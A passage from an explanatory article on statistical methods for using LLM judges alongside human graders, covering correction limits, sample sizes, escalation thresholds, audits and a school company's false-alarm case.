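The last judge has as high an agreement rate as the others, but it is useless because it passes everything. A researcher who plans a study from the agreement rate alone could therefore expect savings that the judge won't provide.

A judge also becomes less useful as the models it grades improve. If a judge correctly grades 85% of good answers and 85% of bad ones, the gain is at most 1.96 for a model that passes half the time. The limit falls to 1.35 for a model that passes 90% of the time, because the judge's false alarms then outnumber the real failures it catches.

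### When the limit does not apply

The limit applies only if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades. If it makes only a fraction ε as many, the largest possible gain rises to 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth as many mistakes could in principle make each human grade as informative as 20. This can happen when a strong model grades a weak one, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, noticing that a health answer never mentions an ambulance takes less medical knowledge than deciding that the patient needs one.

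In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, gains above two were rare even where the theorem allowed them. On MMLU, they appeared only when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and many gains were far smaller than two. On MT-Bench, the gain from using GPT-4 as the judge came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. That fits the worked example, since GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench voters 85% of the time when neither called a tie. The models in these tests are old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so it also applies when a new judge grades a still better model.

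A judge can also report how confident it is instead of only passing or failing an answer. This raised the gains on MMLU a little. Llama 3.1 405B's gain slightly exceeded two when it judged a model 5% less accurate than itself, but stayed below two when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

Researchers can also get around the limit by assuming more about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false passes into the calculation. If a judge were known to pass 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and it passed 62% of a new model's answers, the true pass rate would be (62 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 60%, with no new human grades. But researchers must first establish those two rates, and the judge may wrongly pass a new model's bad answers more often. Human grades on a random sample of the new model's answers would remove that risk but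 require more labels.

### Noisy and biased human grades

The correction moves the judge's average toward the average that the human graders would give. If the graders' average is wrong, the corrected estimate will be wrong too. Suppose 80% of answers are good, and the graders misgrade 10% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. On average, they would pass 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of answers. The correction would then change a flawless judge's estimate from 80% to about 74%.

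Human noise also limits how many grades the judge can save. Under the simple error model from earlier, if two people agree on a share A of items that are evenly split between passes and fails, even a flawless judge has a ρ² of only 2A − 1 with one person's grades, so its largest gain is 1 / (2 − 2A). At the 71% agreement of GDPval's professionals, this is 1.72, so adding the judge could make 200 of their comparisons worth at most about 345. The researcher would still have to correct a flawless judge, because they can't know that it is flawless.

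What a judge predicts therefore matters as much as which judge is used. Norman and colleagues' two best judges agreed with MT-Bench voters 85% of the time but were right on 96% of JudgeBench's pairs. If these rates held in a comparison of two evenly matched chatbots, the largest gain would be 1.96-fold for predicting votes and about 6.5-fold for predicting correctness.

The corrected estimate also depends on whether the human grader is consistently strict or lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, three human raters graded the same 50 answers and found 52%, 54% and 70% of them appropriate. The four model judges accepted 14 to 32 percentage points more than the rater who accepted 52%. Correcting the judges with that rater's grades would give an estimate near 52%, while using the most lenient rater's grades would give one near 70%. Neither estimate's confidence interval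 would account for the difference between raters. If several people each graded a random part of the sample, the correction would at least reflect their average standard.

Some of these differences come from vague instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with three doctoral students on texts from 14 political science papers. The models disagreed with the students mostly on texts the students also disagreed about. Clarifying a vague set of instructions reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models. A researcher whose judge has a low ρ should therefore reread the instructions before paying for more grades.

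### How many human grades to collect

The same formulas give the size of the sample. For a 95% margin of error of m on a pass rate near 50%,

n = 1.96² × 0.25 × (1 − ρ²) / m²

| Margin of error | People alone | With a judge, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 49 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 196 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,225 |

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) derives such sample sizes for studies that need a given chance of detecting a difference.

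*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human grades for each condition and measure, and advises against using a judge if ρ² is below 0.2, where the gain is at most 1.25. By this rule, GDPval's judge would not be worth using, and GPT-4o-mini's gains on Chatbot Arena would be borderline.

Thirty grades are enough to run the calculation but too few for a precise estimate. With a ρ of 0.7, the margin of error would still be about 13 points. If the judge agreed with people on about 85% of the 30 answers, its true agreement could be anywhere from 68% to 94%, and the largest gain anywhere from 1.2 to 4.2. With 200 answers, the range for agreement would narrow to 79–89%.

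The researcher has to write and test the judge's prompt on data other than the 200 human-graded answers. If someone edits the prompt until the judge matches those 200 grades, the gap between judge and human grades will be smaller on those answers than on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small.

Each model being compared also needs its own human grades, since the judge may favor one of them. Comparing ten chatbots with 200 grades each therefore requires 2,000 grades. In the worked example, if the grades for two chatbots are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a lead of about ten points can be detected reliably. Grading both chatbots' answers to the same questions usually reduces this error, because a hard question then lowers both scores.

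Some answers need a second human grade so that the noise in the human grades can be measured. In *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), four people labeled an unusually large sample of 12,980 records, but each record had only one labeler, so the study could not measure agreement between labelers.

Agreement measured on a very small overlap can also mislead. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.24 among four experts on six shared counseling sessions. On other sessions that two of them had rated, the intraclass correlation was between 0.77 and 0.85. The six sessions were similar in quality, which lowers alpha, and the experts' ratings were within one point of each other 94% of the time.

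The number of answers graded twice matters more than their share of the sample. If two people agree on 80% of the answers they both grade, the margin of error on that figure is about 18 points with 20 answers graded twice, 11 points with 50 and 8 points with 100. Once the researcher has measured agreement well, a single grade is enough for the remaining answers.

### Stratified sampling

A judge may be excellent on some kinds of output and poor on others, but a simple random sample treats all outputs alike. In stratified sampling, the researcher divides the outputs into groups, draws a random sample from each, corrects the judge within each group, and averages the results, weighted by group size.

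Suppose four-fifths of the answers are easy and the rest are hard, and the judge agrees with people on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Half of each group passes, and the judge wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails. The table shows how much 200 human grades are worth when combined with unlimited judge grades.

| Design | Easy answers graded | Hard answers graded | Worth |
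|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample, one correction | about 160 | about 40 | 473 |
| Separate corrections | 160 | 40 | 581 |
| Separate corrections, more people on hard answers | 128 | 72 | 674 |

The best number of human grades for a group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation the judge leaves unexplained, σ_h × √(1 − ρ²). Kim likewise recommends more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly.

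This example assumes a favorable case, in which the researcher can separate easy answers from hard ones in advance. Dorner and colleagues looked for such groups by analyzing each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the gain stayed below two in every subject. When those models judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded two in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama.

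### Samples that are not random

The correction works because the gap in the sample is, on average, the same as the gap in all the outputs. Suppose the judge in the last example gives easy answers the right pass rate, but its pass rate for hard answers is 25 percentage points too high. Hard answers are a fifth of the total, so its overall pass rate is 5 points too high.

If people grade only hard answers, perhaps because the judge was unsure about them, the researcher subtracts 25 points instead of 5, and the estimate is 20 points too low. If people grade only easy answers, the researcher subtracts nothing, and the estimate stays 5 points too high. The confidence interval doesn't account for either error, because it reflects only chance variation within the sample. Boyeau and colleagues warn that their guarantees no longer hold then.

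Researchers can choose some outputs for human grading more often than others if they record the probability of choosing each one. If people grade half of the hard answers and a twentieth of the easy ones, each graded easy answer must count ten times as much as each graded hard one in the correction. The correction fails if some outputs had no chance of selection, because weighting the graded answers cannot make up for the missing ones.

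When the sample comes from a different population, such as laboratory volunteers instead of a product's users, the researcher has to estimate the unknown selection probabilities. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* addresses cases where both the raters and the outputs differ from those in real use. It supplements the human ratings with ratings from a model that imitates particular kinds of human rater. Such methods can reduce the bias, but they depend on statistical assumptions that a random sample would make unnecessary.

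## Sending only the doubtful cases to people

In **escalation**, a model judge grades every item, and a person grades those where the judge's confidence falls below a threshold. This suits projects that need a reliable grade for each item, such as filtering training data or searching for dangerous answers, because human graders are most useful on the items the judge is likely to get wrong. If people grade only the hardest answers, however, their grades give a misleading estimate of a chatbot's average.

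### Estimating the judge's confidence

Escalation works only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. The simplest measures of confidence are the probability the judge assigns to its verdict and the number it gives when asked how sure it is. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found both far too high. When GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two chatbot answers, it agreed with people 72% of the time, and its confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes the same problem.

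Jung and colleagues instead simulate a small panel of annotators. The prompt shows the model five choices by one real annotator and asks which answer that annotator would pick next. They repeat this for five annotators and average the probabilities. If four of the predictions give answer A a 90% chance and the fifth gives it 20%, the verdict is A with 76% confidence. The method reduced the average error in confidence to 9.5 points for chatbot answers, and from 19.6 to 3.9 points for summaries.

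When the examples had random labels, the errors were still only 11.3 and 7.9 points, so most of this gain came from showing the model examples and averaging several predictions. Only a small part came from imitating real people.

### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold lets the judge settle more items but also lets through more mistakes. To choose one, Jung and colleagues use a calibration set, usually 500 items that people have already graded:

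1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the items it would accept.
2. Calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, allowing for the small sample.
3. If the limit is within the allowed rate, lower the threshold and test again. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose that at one threshold the judge accepts 200 calibration items and disagrees with people on 20. The observed disagreement rate is 10%, but its upper limit, at 90% confidence, is about 13%. The threshold therefore passes if the company requires 85% agreement, but not if it requires 90%. To pass at 90%, the judge could disagree with people on at most 14 of the 200 items.

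The exact guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of calibration set,

P(judge agrees with people, given that its confidence reaches the threshold) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the disagreement the company will tolerate, and δ is the risk that an unlucky calibration set leads to a bad threshold. Jung and colleagues set δ to 0.1. The proof assumes that the calibration items and the new items are independent random draws from the same population.

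The guarantee applies to average agreement over all accepted items, so a judge could agree with people on 95% of casual questions and only 60% of math questions and still meet a target of 85%. It also covers only agreement, so it does not rule out biases that the judge shares with people.

Jung and colleagues also tried leaving out the safety margin and using the lowest threshold at which GPT-4's observed disagreement on the calibration set was within the limit. On summaries, this method met the target on new items in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

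*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that lets the judge accept more items. It keeps the error rate within a limit α on average over possible calibration sets, rather than with 90% probability for the researcher's own set. The rule allows up to (α × accepted items) − 1 disagreements. For 200 accepted items and a 10% limit, that is 19 disagreements, compared with 14 under the stricter method.

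### How many items the judge can settle

Jung and colleagues used three judges in sequence. Mistral-7B graded first, GPT-3.5 graded the items on which Mistral-7B had low confidence, and GPT-4-turbo graded those that still remained.

| Task | Required agreement | Items accepted | Random splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
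| Auto-J, which includes ties | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

When GPT-4 graded every pair, it agreed with people on only about 78% of the Arena pairs and 63% of the Auto-J pairs. Jung and colleagues improve on this by leaving the hard cases ungraded, but a company that needs everything graded would have to pay people to grade 37% to 57% of the items.

Stricter limits quickly become impractical on tasks like these. Badshah and colleagues' strongest judge on MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B, accepted 54% of pairs with a 10% error limit but only 7% with a 5% limit, even though they excluded ties. Newer judges should be able to decide a larger share. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also increases this share by giving uncertain items a second kind of model evaluation before leaving them out.

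People agree with each other less on the items that are sent to them, so a single human grade is less reliable on those items. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes on each of 600 Arena pairs. On pairs the judges accepted, an average of 90.2% of the votes went to the majority choice, compared with 81.5% on the others.

### When new items differ from the calibration set

A company usually calibrates its judge on existing models and then uses it on a new one, which breaks the guarantee's assumption. Jung and colleagues tested this by splitting the Arena data so that no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and test sets. The method still met an 85% target in 91.0% of runs, though the judges accepted only 55.4% of the pairs. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because the chatbots came from the same period and were split at random. On the Remote Labor Index, calibration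 failed on newer and better agents. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that calibration can fail even with identical prompts, because a new model's style or length may affect the judge differently.

The right threshold also depends on the task. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used a cheap model, JEV, as the first judge and sent its uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. To stay within half a percentage point of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, they needed to send it none of the pairs in RewardBench, a collection of mostly ordinary preferences, but 90% of those in JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. They recommend choosing the threshold using about 100 labeled items from the task, with a margin for sampling error.

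### Which items gain most from a human grade

A judge's doubt shows where it may be wrong, but not whether a person would do any better. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order of review should also reflect whether a reviewer can fix the mistake, how much harm it would do and what the review costs. A simple version of this rule is

benefit = (person's accuracy − judge's accuracy) × cost of a mistake − cost of the human grade

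Suppose an LLM judge has a 55% chance of correctly predicting which of two poems readers will prefer, and a person has a 58% chance. The judge has an 88% chance of being right about a drug dose, and a pharmacist has a 98% chance. If a company sends the cases the judge is least confident about to people first, it will send the poems before the dose. But if a mistake about the poems costs $2 and a human grade costs 50 cents, the company loses 44 cents on average by asking a person. If a mistake about the dose costs $100 and the pharmacist charges $3, the company gains $7 on average by asking the pharmacist.

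There is still little evidence for this approach. In the paper's own test, with a budget to review 20% of the answers, ranking by benefit and ranking by risk reduced exposure to wrong answers almost equally. Ranking by benefit did better on another measure, but that result depended on assumptions about which types of error reviewers could fix. A company would also have to estimate human accuracy on each kind of item before it could use the formula.

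*RLTHF* (2025) directs human work toward probable mistakes in training data. An LLM labels preference pairs, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels. They use the reward model's scores to find pairs that the LLM probably mislabeled and pairs that it probably labeled correctly. People relabel the first group, and the researchers train the next reward model on both groups. The paper reports that this matches the quality of fully human-labeled data while avoiding most of the human work.

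That result is about the quality of training data, which is an easier goal than grading each item correctly. A reward model can learn from data with some wrong labels, and its developer can leave out doubtful pairs. In an evaluation, leaving out the doubtful answers would change what the score measures.

### A school company flooded with false alarms

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses model judges to find faulty outputs for its analysts to review. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms came to make up most of the analysts' queue. Each of the 21 judges checks for one kind of failure, such as ignoring a student's distress or stating something false. Over six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. The pass rate for factual accuracy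 once fell from 97% to 11% in a day because a vendor had upgraded the judge model.

False alarms outnumber real failures when failures are rare. If one output in 1,000 is bad and a judge wrongly fails 1% of the good ones, analysts get about ten false alarms for every real failure.

The team made three changes. For most evaluators, the judge now grades an output up to five times, stopping at the first pass, and the output enters the main queue only if it fails every time. Most outputs pass early enough to need about one call. The team also chose the judge model separately for each evaluator and rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear cases fail. Under the old rubric for flattery, for example, a reply could fail for containing three phrases of praise, even if it also gave the student specific corrections.

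Repeated runs remove only the false alarms that vary from run to run. A judge that wrongly fails a good output 30% of the time will do so five times in a row only 0.2% of the time. Requiring five failures in a row can also hide real faults, since a judge that detects a fault 90% of the time will detect it in all five runs only 59% of the time.

The team compared the old and new systems on 2,482 test outputs. Precision is the share of flags that were real failures.

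| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags confirmed as real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The large drop in flags is clear, but the precision figures are less certain. The team checked the old flags with fixed rules and human review, but checked all the new flags by hand. It also tuned the system on these outputs, so precision may be lower on others. Confirmed failures rose even though the filter became more lenient overall, perhaps because the checks differed and the team had made some rubrics stricter about priority failures.

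Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubric changes probably contributed more to the improvement than the repeated runs did. In an early trial with three evaluators, going from one run to three reduced flags by about 40%.

### What a synthetic test set cannot show

To check that the new system still caught serious problems, the team created 570 outputs with severe failures, 12 to 79 for each evaluator. The new system caught all of them, while the weakest of the old evaluators had caught 73%. But for an evaluator tested on only 12 cases, a perfect score is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

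The way the team built the set is a bigger limitation. The team dropped borderline cases and cases where people and model judges disagreed, and it rejected any version of a critical evaluator that missed a case. The 100% result therefore shows that the system catches obvious failures of kinds the team had thought of but, as Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge, not how many subtle or unexpected failures it misses in real use.

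Automated judges can miss many problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a model judge with exhaustive human review of AI agents that handle transactions and found that the judge caught less than a quarter of the problems people found. MagicSchool's evaluators may do much better, but only human review of outputs they passed could show this.

MagicSchool's rule also differs from ordinary escalation by sending doubtful cases, where the judge's runs disagree, to a lower-priority list instead of the main queue. That is reasonable when analysts are looking for recurring faults to fix in the product. Rohlfs and colleagues say it would be wrong for live moderation, which MagicSchool handles separately.

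### A cost example

Suppose a company needs to pass or fail 10,000 answers. An LLM judge costs $12 per 1,000 verdicts, about what Li and colleagues paid for GPT-6 Astra, and a person costs 50 cents per grade, as on MT-Bench. The judge gives high-confidence verdicts on 7,000 answers, and both it and a person would get 5% of those wrong. On the other 3,000, the judge is wrong 35% of the time and a person 20%. These error rates are invented.

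| Scheme | Cost | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | $120 | 1,400 |
| Judge, with one person regrading 3,000 random answers | $1,620 | 1,265 |
| Judge, with one person grading each doubtful answer | $1,870 | 950 |
| Judge, with three people voting on each doubtful answer | $4,870 | 662 |
| One person grading everything | $5,000 | 950 |

The prices of the two escalation schemes include $250 for a calibration set of 500 human grades. With one person grading each doubtful answer, escalation is as accurate as all-human grading at 37% of the price. If three people grade each doubtful answer and make their mistakes independently, escalation costs nearly as much as all-human grading but makes about 30% fewer mistakes.

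Adding a cheaper first judge would barely reduce the total cost, because most of the money goes to human graders. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 verdicts, and running it before GPT-6 cut model fees by 59% in Li and colleagues' main test. The same percentage here would save about $70. Cascades of models save a lot of money when there are millions of verdicts and no human grades.

### Confident errors that nobody sees

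When one person grades each doubtful answer, 350 of the 950 wrong grades are ones the judge gave confidently. No person sees those answers, so better graders would not reduce these errors. If the judge's error rate on the answers it grades confidently rose from 5% to 15%, these errors would increase to 1,050, but the cost and the share of answers sent to people would stay the same.

Judges differ greatly in how many of their errors they make with high confidence. Li and colleagues counted the errors that each judge made with a confidence of at least 0.9. On RewardBench, these were 21% of JEV's errors, 41% of GPT-6's and 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. On JudgeBench, the shares were 12%, 25% and 68%. If people reviewed only the cases below 0.9, they would never see more than half of Gemini's errors.

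Confident errors can also follow a pattern. In another test, 1.5% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong when the better answer was more elaborate, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. Escalating only the doubtful cases would leave much of that bias in the final grades.

Checking a model's grades with a second model is a weak safeguard. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three other models on rubric criteria that people had graded. On JEV's most confident errors, the other models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Independent mistakes would have matched only about half the time. Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the human grades, but asking a second model would not reveal that either.

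### Auditing a random share of accepted items

The remedy is to have people also grade a random sample of the items the judge was sure about. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), an AI agent labeled a large set of records, and people checked 293 random ones plus every record with a low-confidence label. In the random sample, they added 136 missing labels and removed 30. In the 25 low-confidence records outside that sample, they added 2 and removed 25. Checking only the doubtful records would have suggested that the agent applied labels too freely, when its more common mistake was to leave them out.

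In the cost example, auditing 5% of the confident answers adds 350 human grades, or $175. If the auditors made no mistakes, they would find about 18 errors at the judge's usual error rate of 5%, and about 52 if the rate rose to 15%. The audit also lets evaluators correct the overall pass rate, because every answer now has a known chance of getting a human grade. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a correction of this kind with people grading 5% to 15% of items. The correction remained valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of them.

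Auditors make mistakes too. If the auditor and the judge are each independently wrong on 5% of the confident answers, they will disagree on 9.5%, almost twice the judge's error rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a single human grade per answer generally isn't enough to determine the judge's true accuracy if the human error rate is unknown. Some audited answers therefore need a second grade or an expert's decision. To avoid anchoring, auditors should also grade without seeing the judge's verdict, preferably with accepted and doubtful answers mixed together.

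Random audits often miss rare failures. If seven of the 7,000 accepted answers are dangerous, a random sample of 350 has only a 30% chance of including at least one. MagicSchool stopped including random real conversations in its test set partly because failures in them were too rare. A company can audit risky topics more heavily if it knows in advance which topics are risky.

Correcting a problem may also remove much of the saving. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested systems that answer only when they are confident enough, by changing how often the same kinds of input led to a correct answer. After a 5% change, recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 91%, but the system accepted only about half as many items. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system accepted none.
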